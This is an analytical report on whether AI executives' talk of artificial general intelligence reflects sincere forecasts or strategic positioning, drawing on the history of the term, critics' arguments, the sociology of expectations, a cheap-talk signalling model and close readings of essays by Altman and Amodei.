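# AGI talk as industry strategy, and how to tell sincere forecasts from positioning

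## What it means to call AGI talk a strategy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most intellectual work as well as people do. It is the stated goal of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable AI systems. Executives across the industry say that AGI is near or already here, that it will transform the economy and the sciences, and that it may endanger humanity. In this report, AGI talk means public statements like these, including those made in essays, interviews, testimony to legislatures and remarks at product launches.

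Critics who call AGI talk a strategy mean that companies describe their products as steps toward AGI because that description influences investors, lawmakers and the public. This practice is called strategic framing. Defenders reply that the speakers mean what they say, and some add that the speakers are right. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing how loosely the term "AGI" is defined.

### Where the term came from

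The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland. Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing and machine intelligence could start a new arms race and make an armed peace between equals unstable. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in almost any industrial or military operation. The systems did not have to be conscious, as long as they could do tasks such as running a factory or planning a battle.

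Few people read the paper, and the term used today has a separate origin. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and could not settle on a title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The editors objected to the rival phrase "strong AI" because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak and because philosophers already used it for a thesis about machine minds. Goertzel did not love Legg's phrase either, conceding that no real system is totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea what intelligence means.

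So the name "AGI" was framing before any large company had a stake in it. Goertzel and Pennachin chose it with an audience in mind because, as Goertzel told George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, people who talked in the 1990s about building real thinking machines were considered nutcases.

Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and put the phrase "artificial general intelligence" on the front page of the company's first business plan, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI took AGI as its mission in 2015 and published a definition in its charter in 2018.

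### Three definitions

Three sources differ on what would count as AGI: OpenAI's charter, a remark by Legg to *The Atlantic*, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

| Source | AGI is | What counts | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Work that someone would pay for | Which jobs, and whether AI must already be doing them |
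| Legg | an artificial agent able to do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do" | Mental tasks within ordinary reach | Which things, and which people |
| *A Definition of AGI* | an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" | Results on tests built for humans | How far test results carry over to work |

These are different quantities, so the same machine can pass by one measure and fail by another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used sources from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems already are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on psychometric profiles or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and it could not be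 judged under economic definitions like OpenAI's without evidence that AI was replacing labor. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the results reflect one person's judgment, but opinions elsewhere vary just as widely. The Hendrycks team gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, a score of 57%. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but already general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects comparison with humans altogether, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way.

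Looseness of this kind makes some striking statements cheap. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, when AI would be able to start and grow a company worth $1 billion, and offered that as the test of AGI. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered, and then pointed out that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. Later in the same conversation Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero percent. As Kahn tells it, the first remark made the headlines. Under Fridman's test it was arguable, and under most researchers' definitions it was wrong. (OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly went further and wrote a profit threshold for AGI into a contract.)

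Huang spoke again in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. According to the Chinese technology writer 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had shortly before called AGI an extremely vague term and come close to dismissing it as irrelevant marketing.

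Still, the systems behind AGI talk are very capable. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the goal and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. Within days of the release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company says a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof and Astra then helped to formalize and verify it. Astra did worse on messier work, scoring 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles real office processes, and 59.3% on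 Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks. 吴 interprets these results as showing that Astra is strong when rules are clear and answers can be checked, but often fails when the process is long and the goal is vague. In late 2026, critics who call AGI talk hype can plausibly claim that it exaggerates what such systems can do, but not that it has no basis.

### What critics say the talk is for

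The AI Now Institute, a research organization that studies the power of the technology industry, makes the critics' case most fully. In 2025 it wrote that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other means and end. If AGI will solve the hardest problems, almost any harm done in pursuing it looks acceptable. The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate harm from data centers on the grounds that people are not organized to solve climate change anyway and AGI has the best chance of doing so. The institute says that earlier promises of technical fixes had to include some account of how the technology would work, while promises about AGI do not. It also argues that authority shifts toward people who build or use AI and away from those with firsthand knowledge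 of a field, such as nurses with views on how AI should enter patient care.

In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) argue that "AGI" is a vague term, convenient for executives who would like to avoid answering for the billions in private and public money they take in. Belief in AGI, they write, makes a program that is good at predicting words seem fit to fill gaps in social services or do science on its own. It also provides an excuse for abandoning the current social contract, because present needs can supposedly wait if abundance is coming. One of their examples is Altman's idea of "universal basic compute", a share for everyone in the output of a future AGI. They advise anyone who hears a promise or threat of AGI to ask which social or political problem the speaker would like to hide.

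From these and similar writings one can pull out three distinct uses that companies allegedly make of AGI talk.

The most direct use of AGI talk is to justify investment. AI Now argues that a goal always on the horizon keeps money flowing into chips and data centers, and that the belief in scale behind this spending favors the few firms that already control computing power and data. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that a promise as large and uncertain as AGI can extend hype's usually short window of opportunity, sustaining excitement long enough to draw continuous funding. When the investor Masayoshi Son joined President Trump in January 2025 to announce Stargate, a vast AI infrastructure program, he said AGI was coming "very, very soon". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in R&D World, says society is making literally a trillion-dollar bet on the premise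 that AGI is close.

Critics make two opposing charges about how AGI talk affects regulation. The first is that it delays rules. AI Now says it gives governments an excuse not to act while existing AI affects people's lives, and Hanna and Bender link promises of AGI to the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in 2025 as part of a funding bill. The second is that it encourages regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they were meant to restrain. If AI is seen as dangerous, the state could decide to trust only a few large, well-connected firms with it and ban the rest. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rejects the charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), calls this its most popular version. A company could well pursue both aims, with different audiences or in different years. But a critic who treats both support for rules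 and opposition to them as proof of strategy is no longer testing whether the company has one.

The remaining use of AGI talk is to recast competition as a race. Restraint then looks pointless, because if one company does not build AGI, another will. Applied to countries, the same reasoning makes speed a national interest. AI Now argues that the US government accepted this reasoning under both Biden and Trump, and that warnings of catastrophe strengthen it, because such a powerful technology seems like one to keep from China. Whether race talk helps a company depends a good deal on what the speaker recommends, since people who want to slow down also use it. Gubrud described a race in order to argue for arms control. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, said on a podcast in 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, that he feared an arms race among AI companies and hoped they could cooperate instead.

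### Function, belief and truth

Each of these charges is about what the talk does for the speaker. Whether the speaker believes it and whether it is true are separate questions. Early AI research offers a case in which the answers to these three questions differ.

John McCarthy and three colleagues coined "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that it was a marketing term from the start, because the applicants needed a label that would tie together a mixed set of problems, appeal to a funder and set them apart from the neighboring field of cybernetics. The talk was useful, but it also seems to have been sincere. According to the encyclopedia article *Artificial general intelligence*, the first generation of AI researchers were convinced that machines of general intelligence would exist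 within a few decades. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He was wrong. A skeptic in 1965 who had uncovered the funding motive would have been right that the talk served to attract money, but probably wrong to accuse Simon of lying. The skeptic would also have been right to conclude that the machines were not coming on schedule, but the motive was no evidence for that.

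Critics of AGI talk claim less about sincerity than readers often suppose. Hanna and Bender call AGI a myth, but a myth can be sincerely believed. They mention that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!", which suggests belief more than salesmanship. AI Now's argument about investment would hold even if every executive sincerely believed in AGI. The institute also disputed the technical claims. It called the models of 2025 shallow and cited a survey in which 76% of respondents, from a pool of nearly five hundred AI researchers, thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to yield AGI. The results of 2026 have made the remark about shallowness out of date, but they don't affect the argument about who benefits. Some critics do question motives. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, treats even predictions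 of disaster as a way to win press and impress investors.

Alexander mainly argues that the people giving warnings believe them. He says that experts with no ties to the large companies are just as worried as those inside, and that the company leaders who now give warnings gave the same ones before they had companies. Amodei was debating the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in 2013, when he did not work in technology. This is good evidence that he did not invent the worry to sell a product. It is weaker evidence against the claim that AGI talk serves as a strategy, because expressing a belief he has held since 2013 can still help him raise money in 2026. It also concerns danger, whereas much of the case for investment rests on the claim that AGI is close, and a person can be sincere about the danger while exaggerating how close AGI is.

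The AI researcher David Krueger took a middle position in testimony to Canada's parliament, recorded on openparliament.ca. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product, but said that the fear of human extinction from AI is decades old, predating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that calling it a corporate stunt is "demonstrably false". On this view, AGI talk is useful, mostly sincere, and correct in its central warning.

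### Why motive still matters

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. *Forms of the Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes a reason why someone believes a claim from a reason why it is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that the rush to build superhuman AI is likely to kill everyone, apply this distinction to AI in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Whether executives profit from talk of danger, they write, "can tell us a little about how much to trust the CEOs". But it can't show how a smarter-than-human machine would behave, which has to be judged by looking at the technology.

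But trust is often the issue. Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies*, a teaching text in logic, describes both fallacious and legitimate ways of criticizing a speaker's circumstances. Much depends on whether the speaker has given an argument or only testimony. A listener can check an argument's premises regardless of who put them together. The ARC-AGI-3 result is closer to this kind, since ARC Prize, the outside organization behind the test, ran the evaluation and published both scores. With testimony, the listener has only the speaker's word, so the speaker's reliability is part of the evidence. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Do we underuse the genetic heuristic*, credits Hal Finney with naming this legitimate use of a claim's origins the "genetic heuristic". Aguilera Briones argues similarly that a definition from a party with a financial stake in the verdict is "not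 thereby false", but is a poor public standard, much like a safety rule that the regulated firm wrote for itself.

If an executive would have announced AGI regardless of the state of the research, the announcement should be discounted, but it gives no reason to think AGI is far away. C. S. Lewis jokingly called the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how they came to be so silly "Bulverism". People writing about AGI can easily fall into this habit, because the motives are easier to see than the research.

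Much AGI talk is testimony about things outsiders cannot inspect, such as unreleased models, internal trends and the speaker's own confidence. In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Readers could not check that confidence or the research behind it, so they could only compare how likely Altman was to write the sentence if it were true with how likely he was to write it if it were false.

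## When a statement by an interested party carries information

Those two likelihoods are harder to compare because Altman's statement could itself affect when AGI arrives. Investors who believed it might fund OpenAI, and engineers who believed it might go to work there. Either would bring AGI closer, if anyone can build it at all. Social scientists have studied this effect for more than thirty years, mostly in other technologies. Their work explains why companies make so many promises, and economists have a separate theory of when a listener should believe them.

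### How a promise turns into a requirement

The sociology of expectations studies how promises about a future technology shape funding, work and policy in the present. One of its classic texts, Van Lente's doctoral thesis *Promising technology* (1993), examines a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race for high-definition television. Its central claim is that promises turn into requirements.

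The process begins with a promise general enough to interest people who want different things. Ventures with nothing to sell depend on such promises most. Brown and Michael (2003) point out in *A Sociology of Expectations* that investment has to continue through the years before anyone has shown that a technology is useful. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, sums up the argument of *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown, Van Lente and colleagues, 2006) that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. Each of these also helps to attract the others. A researcher who would have avoided AGI in the 1990s, when the subject was disreputable, can now respectably join a company with billions in funding, and the hire then helps to persuade the next investor.

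Other people then begin to treat the promise as an obligation. Funders, customers and regulators turn the general claim into specific demands, compare progress with milestones, and expect an explanation when a milestone is delayed. The promoters then strengthen the promise, qualify it or drop it, and the cycle starts again. Rivals come under pressure too. Joly and Le Renard (2021) describe how promises make a new technology seem necessary and coordinate the expectations of many actors. A company's board may want a plan for AGI because competitors have one, even if no board member has a view about when AGI will come.

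Promoters of a technology can use both its success and its failure to argue for more support. Success makes their next promise more credible, and *Democracy versus innovation* (2019), an essay on a Delft University of Technology blog, lists the usual excuses for failure: too little money, too much legislation, and a society that was not ready.

Milestones are supposed to keep interested parties' claims in check, but they work badly for AGI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* contrasts technologies that have vague or general uses with narrowly defined ones such as insulin. A vague promise appeals to more kinds of people, and its promoters can change direction or rename it after a disappointment, whereas a failure with insulin is plain and hard to recover from. AGI is a vague promise because a company can miss it under one definition and reach it under another.

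On this account, a promise that attracts resources can still be useful, sincere and true. Companies and governments raced to develop high-definition television, and people now own high-definition televisions. But money does not guarantee a result, and an AGI company can spend a great deal on chips without making the discovery it needs.

### When critics repeat the promise

Opponents of a technology can reinforce its promoters' claims. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, named this problem "criti-hype" in an essay called *You're Doing It Wrong*. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) defines Vinsel's term as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype". The critic accepts the promoter's account of what the technology can do, but calls it terrible instead of wonderful.

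*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) cites Senator Jeff Merkley's worry that emotion recognition, software that is supposed to read feelings from faces, could help governments spot dissidents in public with great accuracy. If the software can't read emotions, voicing that worry advertises an ability it doesn't have. A ban justified this way would protect people where it applied, but it would also seem to confirm the vendors' claims everywhere else, and so might speed up sales to sectors without protection.

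Umbau's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* makes the same complaint about the March 2023 open letter calling on AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 27,000 people signed the letter, which raised the question of whether society should risk losing control of its civilization. According to Umbau, newspapers repeated its dramatic claims uncritically while the public ignored researchers who had warned for years about surveillance, exploited labor and concentrated power. Journalists certainly contribute to the hype. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied company websites, blog posts by and interviews with prominent technology figures, and articles in *The New York Times*, and traced the hype around chatbots to an interaction between privileged promoters and a media frenzy.

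However, a charge of criti-hype depends on whether the technology works. Merkley's worry was criti-hype only if emotion recognition doesn't work. Umbau calls the pause letter's central claim nonsense, arguing that ChatGPT is a text generator with no idea what it is doing and that no one should see it as a step toward AGI. That view was common in 2023, but the results of 2026 have made it hard to hold. If a capability is real, a critic who describes it is giving a warning. The warning may still attract investors, and the term criti-hype identifies that effect, but anyone who uses the term to dismiss a danger is assuming that the capability isn't real.

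According to a summary on the blog Critical Studies of Education & Technology, Vinsel also argued in 2024 that researchers who publicly deplore the harms of technology too often study newly hyped technologies, which are not yet in wide use, and neglect those that are hurting people now. This objection applies even if the hype is accurate, because attention is limited and a promoter can direct it with true claims.

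### Cheap talk

Economists study a narrower problem in which one person knows something, another has to act on it, and the two want somewhat different things. They call a statement "cheap talk" when it costs nothing to make and no one can check it at the time. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. In a 2025 economics lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, the instructor works through its simplest case, which needs only school algebra. Applied to AGI forecasts, the better-informed party is an AI company and the other party is its investors.

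Let *t* be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how near AGI is, with 0 for very far and 1 for imminent. The company knows *t*. The investors know only that every value is equally likely. The company sends a message, and the investors then choose an amount *y* to invest, also on a scale from 0 to 1. They want *y* to match *t*, and their loss is the square of the difference, (*y* − *t*)². The company wants them to invest *b* more than that, so its loss is (*y* − *t* − *b*)². Everyone knows the company's bias, *b*. Both sides agree that AGI deserves more money the nearer it is.

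Fully honest reporting can't last. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the investors believe whatever number they hear. When the true value is 0.5, the company wants them to invest 0.6, so it reports 0.6. The investors can work this out, so they stop taking the company's numbers at face value.

A cruder message can survive. Let the company say only "low" or "high", with a cutoff *c* between them. Investors who hear "low" know that *t* is somewhere between 0 and *c*, so they invest the average, *c*/2. Investors who hear "high" invest (1 + *c*)/2. For the company to use the words honestly, it must be indifferent between them when *t* is exactly *c*. At that point its ideal investment is *c* + *b*, and because squared losses are symmetrical, the ideal has to lie halfway between the two amounts on offer:

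*c* + *b* = *c*/2 + 1/4, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. "Low" brings an investment of 0.15 and "high" brings 0.65. Suppose the true value is 0.2, so the company wants 0.3. If it says "low", it gets 0.15 less than it wants, and if it says "high", it gets 0.35 more. It tells the truth because the only exaggeration available would take the investment further from the amount it wants.

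Finer messages require a smaller bias. Each interval has to be 4*b* longer than the one below it, or the company will be tempted to claim the higher one, and all the intervals have to fit between 0 and 1. Three messages therefore need a bias below 1/12, about 0.083, and in general *k* messages need a bias below 1/(2*k*(*k* − 1)). At 0.1, "low" and "high" are all the company can get across. At 0.25 the cutoff falls to zero, and from there on no message carries any information. (Sobel and Crawford proved the general result for a much wider class of cases. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof and repaired it, and the theorem stands.)

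A precise forecast from a biased company is therefore no more informative than a rough one. Investors who hear "within two years" from a company with a bias of 0.1 should take it only as "high". Unwelcome news is also more informative than welcome news. Before any message, the investors would invest 0.5. "High" raises that by 0.15, while "low" cuts it by 0.35, because a company that wants money says "low" only across a narrow range of bad cases. An executive who says that AGI is far off deserves more attention than one who says it is near, provided that the remark goes against the speaker's interest. Huang's estimate of a zero percent chance that AI agents could build Nvidia is a doubtful example because, although it sounds like an admission, it also flattered Nvidia.

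The model always has another possible outcome, which economists call babbling. If investors ignore everything the company says, the company has no reason to make its statements informative, so investors are right to ignore them. Blanket cynicism about AGI talk can therefore sustain itself even when the two sides' interests overlap enough for them to communicate.

### Where real companies differ from the model

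Some of the model's assumptions make talk look less informative than it is, and others do the reverse.

In the model, the company speaks only once, but real executives speak every month and will want money again, so a false alarm this year could make the next one less persuasive. This gives them a reason to be careful only if listeners can eventually tell that the alarm was false and the executives still need those listeners by then. Altman gave no date by which his claim to know how to build AGI would count as false.

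A real company also speaks to several audiences, because the same interview reaches investors, recruits, regulators and rivals. Saying that AGI is close may please investors, but it may also alarm regulators and push rivals to spend more. When a claim would help the company with one audience and hurt it with another, a public statement can be more believable than a private pitch to any single audience. This does not hold when the claim suits every audience, for instance when investors hear a business opportunity and security officials hear a reason to stay ahead of China.

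Listeners in the model know the speaker's bias. Outsiders can at least guess the direction of that bias when a speaker claims that AGI is near, but they can't agree on it when the claim is that AGI is dangerous, so they don't know which way to correct. Critics have said both that such warnings bring companies favorable regulation and that companies want no regulation at all.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from models of verifiable disclosure, in which speakers may keep silent but cannot lie. Work on these models began with Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. Silence is informative in such cases. If a company could submit its AI model to a respected outside test and publishes nothing, listeners may reasonably suspect a poor score. The ARC-AGI-3 results for GPT-6 Astra come close to verifiable disclosure, while Brockman's "I do think we're there" is much nearer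 to cheap talk. Statements in a share-offering document fall somewhere between, since misleading investors there can lead to a lawsuit.

The model also assumes that the company wants a particular amount of money, and wants less when AGI is further off. But a startup that will take every dollar it can get has reason to say AGI is close whatever the state of its research, so investors learn nothing from its forecast. An employer who asks job applicants whether they are good workers learns nothing for the same reason, since they all say yes.

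The model also assumes that the nearness of AGI is fixed and known to the company. If the sociologists are right, it isn't fixed, because a convincing message brings in money, which may bring AGI nearer. An investor who funds a company because of an exaggerated claim could therefore help make the claim come true. The company also may not know how near AGI is, in which case even an honest executive can't tell investors.

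### Signals that cost something

When people's words aren't credible, their actions can still be informative. The economist Michael Spence explained how in a 1970s model of the job market. Employers can't see who is capable, and everyone claims to be, but college takes less effort for capable students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a degree brings a pay rise worth 100, and that the effort of getting one is equivalent to losing 60 for a capable student and 120 for a weaker one. Only capable students enroll, so employers can identify them by the degree even if college teaches them nothing.

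If the 120 were 70 instead, both kinds of student would enroll, and the degree would reveal nothing even though it was expensive for everyone. A cost is therefore a signal only if it is too high for someone who lacks the quality or belief in question. If an AI company gives up revenue because of a danger it has warned about, outsiders should ask whether a company that did not believe in the danger would have made the same sacrifice, perhaps for the publicity.

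In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat investment as an implicit forecast. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and similar companies were putting more than $300 billion a year into AI infrastructure. By comparison, the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade. Sarma and colleagues call the present spending "skin in the game" that distinguishes the current boom from earlier waves of hype.

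They then give reasons why companies might spend this much without believing that AGI is close. Falling behind a rival that got there first would be catastrophic, so even a doubtful company may pay to keep up. The largest companies also have a lot of capital and few equally attractive investments. And because the biggest spenders often make the boldest forecasts, their budgets and forecasts reinforce each other and do not count as independent confirmation. In Spence's terms, the spending may not separate believers from doubters, since both may do it. An executive who spends outside investors' money on data centers has shown that the investors were convinced, but has not risked a personal fortune.

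### Putting numbers on it

A likelihood ratio expresses all of this in one figure. It is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds you started with by this ratio gives the updated odds. The numbers below are invented and concern only whether a speaker is sincere.

Suppose that 80% of sincere executives would say publicly that AGI is near, and so would 70% of insincere ones. The ratio is 80/70, or about 1.14, so a listener who began at even odds that an executive is sincere would move to about 53% after hearing the statement. Suppose also that 30% of sincere executives would perform a certain action, but only 3% of insincere ones would. The ratio is 10, and seeing the action instead would move the same listener to about 91%. A skeptic who began at 10% would reach 11% after the statement alone and 53%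 after the action alone.

| Evidence (invented figures) | If sincere | If insincere | Ratio | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that AGI is near | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 53% | 11% |
| Takes the costly action | 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% | 53% |
| Does not take the action | 70% | 97% | 0.72 | 42% | 7% |

Most sincere executives in this example don't take the costly action, so failing to take it is weak evidence of insincerity. Yet critics often cite such inaction. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) notes that executives including Elon Musk signed a 2023 letter calling for a moratorium and that none of them then observed it. This counts against them, but the letter asked all labs to pause together, and a sincere signer might well think that pausing alone would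 give the lead to someone less careful.

Repetition is easy to overrate. Ten independent speakers, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.14, would together move a listener from 50% to about 79%. But one executive who says the same thing in ten interviews adds very little after the first, because anyone willing to say it once, whether from sincere belief or as positioning, was likely to say it again.

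Much of the dispute over AI warnings is about how likely an insincere executive would be to issue one. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among many others, signed a statement on the existential risk of AI. According to PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organized the statement, called it a "coming out" for people who had worried in private. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". They were judging the same text but differed over how likely an insincere executive was to sign it.

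Kayser-Bril's history is relevant to that ratio, but it weakens the article's own conclusion. In December 1953 cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to call for more research instead of admitting harm. Other industries copied them, and even the nuclear industry, which had real catastrophes to explain, always played down its risks. Kayser-Bril presents the AI companies' strategy as radically new. But if insincere companies had nearly always denied danger, then in 2023 a company's warning that its own product could end civilization was better evidence of sincerity than most corporate statements are. Kayser-Bril answers that the warnings benefited the companies by drawing attention away from present harms while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and that by September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating them. That would lower the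 ratio for 2023 only if executives could foresee that benefit. It lowers the ratio more for warnings made in 2026, because everyone has now had the chance to see the effect of the earlier ones.

### Beliefs that pay

Many people don't fit well into either of the two kinds of speaker discussed so far, those who believe the claim and those who don't. They may have a motivated belief, which is one a person sincerely holds partly because it is useful. An executive whose company is worth more if AGI is near can form such a belief without ever deciding to deceive anyone, just by finding the encouraging results more interesting than the discouraging ones, hiring people who agree, and settling on a definition of AGI that the next model will probably meet.

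The essays of AI executives can be read as calculated signals, in which talk of inevitability supports the company's valuation and talk of humanity keeps regulators calm. Barkett thinks this reading is correct but incomplete, because it assumes that the executives' interests were fixed before they began to write. In Barkett's view, an executive who writes such an essay also takes on the role of authorized steward of humanity's future, and that role brings its own interests. This is hard to test, but people do come to believe in a job they have been describing to others.

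Motivated belief undermines the costly signal, because someone who sincerely believes that AGI is near will make sacrifices to act on that belief, whatever its source. The action is good evidence of belief, but outsiders still have to judge how closely the belief follows the facts. Selection can weaken that connection even without wishful thinking, since people who already expected AGI soon were the most likely to found companies to build it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of AI executives would believe AGI was near if it was, and 60% would believe it if it wasn't. A listener who starts at even odds that AGI is near, and then becomes certain that an executive sincerely believes it is, should move only to 60%.

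It is still possible to detect a motivated belief, but the tests that catch liars won't do it.

| Test | Strategic speaker | Motivated believer | Impartial believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private remarks | Differ from public ones | Match public ones | Match public ones |
| A large bet on the claim | Avoids it | Takes it | Takes it |
| A change in the speaker's stake | The talk changes | The belief gradually changes | Nothing changes |
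| Errors over many forecasts | Lean toward the stake | Lean toward the stake | Fall on both sides |

Private messages and bets can expose an executive who is pretending, but a motivated believer passes both tests. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with a stake in AI companies may have reason to distort prices in prediction markets, where traders bet on future events, to influence what others think about AGI. Someone with a fortune in AI shares could accept a small loss on a bet as an advertising expense.

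A forecast is easier to judge when the forecaster's stake has changed. If an executive began to expect AGI sooner after founding a company, and equally informed outsiders did not, the stake is a plausible cause. Amodei worried about superintelligence before he co-founded Anthropic, so his stake in the company did not give rise to that worry, but his view of how soon AGI will arrive would have to be checked separately. Forecasts can also be compared before and after people leave a company and sell their shares, although those who leave may have been doubters all along.

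A forecaster's errors over many forecasts are the most direct evidence of bias, but they take the longest to collect. An impartial forecaster should be too early about as often as too late, while a motivated one should keep missing in the profitable direction. Herbert Simon's prediction of 1965 was much too early, but we can't tell from one bad forecast whether it came from wishful thinking or an honest mistake about a new science. Even a run of misses in the same direction may not be evidence of bias if they all follow from one wrong assumption about, say, how fast computers will improve.

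Sarma and colleagues report that even people who share an employer, a background and a body of evidence often disagree sharply about when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be. If an employer's interests determined what its staff believed, colleagues would agree much more than they do.

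## Close readings of company essays and speeches

Executives publish much of their AGI talk as essays, which anyone can study. Several researchers have looked for strategy in their wording. Barkett made the most detailed attempt, comparing two essays that the heads of rival companies posted on their personal websites within weeks of each other in 2024.

Altman's "The Intelligence Age" appeared on September 23 and runs to about 1,000 words. Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" followed in October and is about ten times as long. Altman writes in confident declarations, while Amodei hedges often and works through biology, neuroscience, poverty, government and work. Barkett chose two texts of the same kind because comparing a shareholder letter with testimony to Congress, for example, would confuse differences between companies with differences between genres. He uses critical discourse analysis,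 a form of close reading that examines what a writer includes and leaves out, and how the wording relates to the writer's institutional position.

### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Barkett's main concept, the sociotechnical imaginary, comes from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study how science and politics shape each other. It is a group's shared vision of a desirable future, reached through science and technology, that institutions back and leaders perform in public. They developed the idea by comparing countries. For example, the US government promoted nuclear power through its "Atoms for Peace" program, and South Korea made nuclear energy part of its plan for national development.

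Unlike a forecast, an imaginary also includes a view of how people ought to live, and it needs a speaker with authority. If an anonymous blogger predicts the end of disease, few people will plan around it, but the same prediction from the head of a company building the technology can become part of a shared plan. Once people are used to the vision, they stop noticing the choices behind it and begin to see one possible future as the only one.

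Barkett argues that the concept fits companies, even though they have no voters or armies, because a corporate vision, like a state's, settles who has the authority to steer a technology. But citizens who dislike a government's nuclear policy can vote it out, and they have no such power over OpenAI or Anthropic. That would be a concern even if both chief executives were sincere.

### The four moves

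Barkett reads both Altman and Amodei as making prophecies while denying that they do so. Amodei begins by explaining that he has said little about AI's benefits because he doesn't want to sound like a propagandist and is put off by AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then suggests that within five to ten years of its arrival, powerful AI could eliminate most cancer, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan. Barkett argues that the opening deflects a whole category of criticism but, unlike ordinary hedging, does not narrow the claims that follow.

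Altman fits this pattern less well. Barkett cites Altman's admission that AI "will not be an entirely positive story", which concedes a risk but does not disclaim prophecy. A line quoted in Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) would have been a better example. In an essay about the future, Altman calls that future "so bright that no one can do it justice" by writing about it now.

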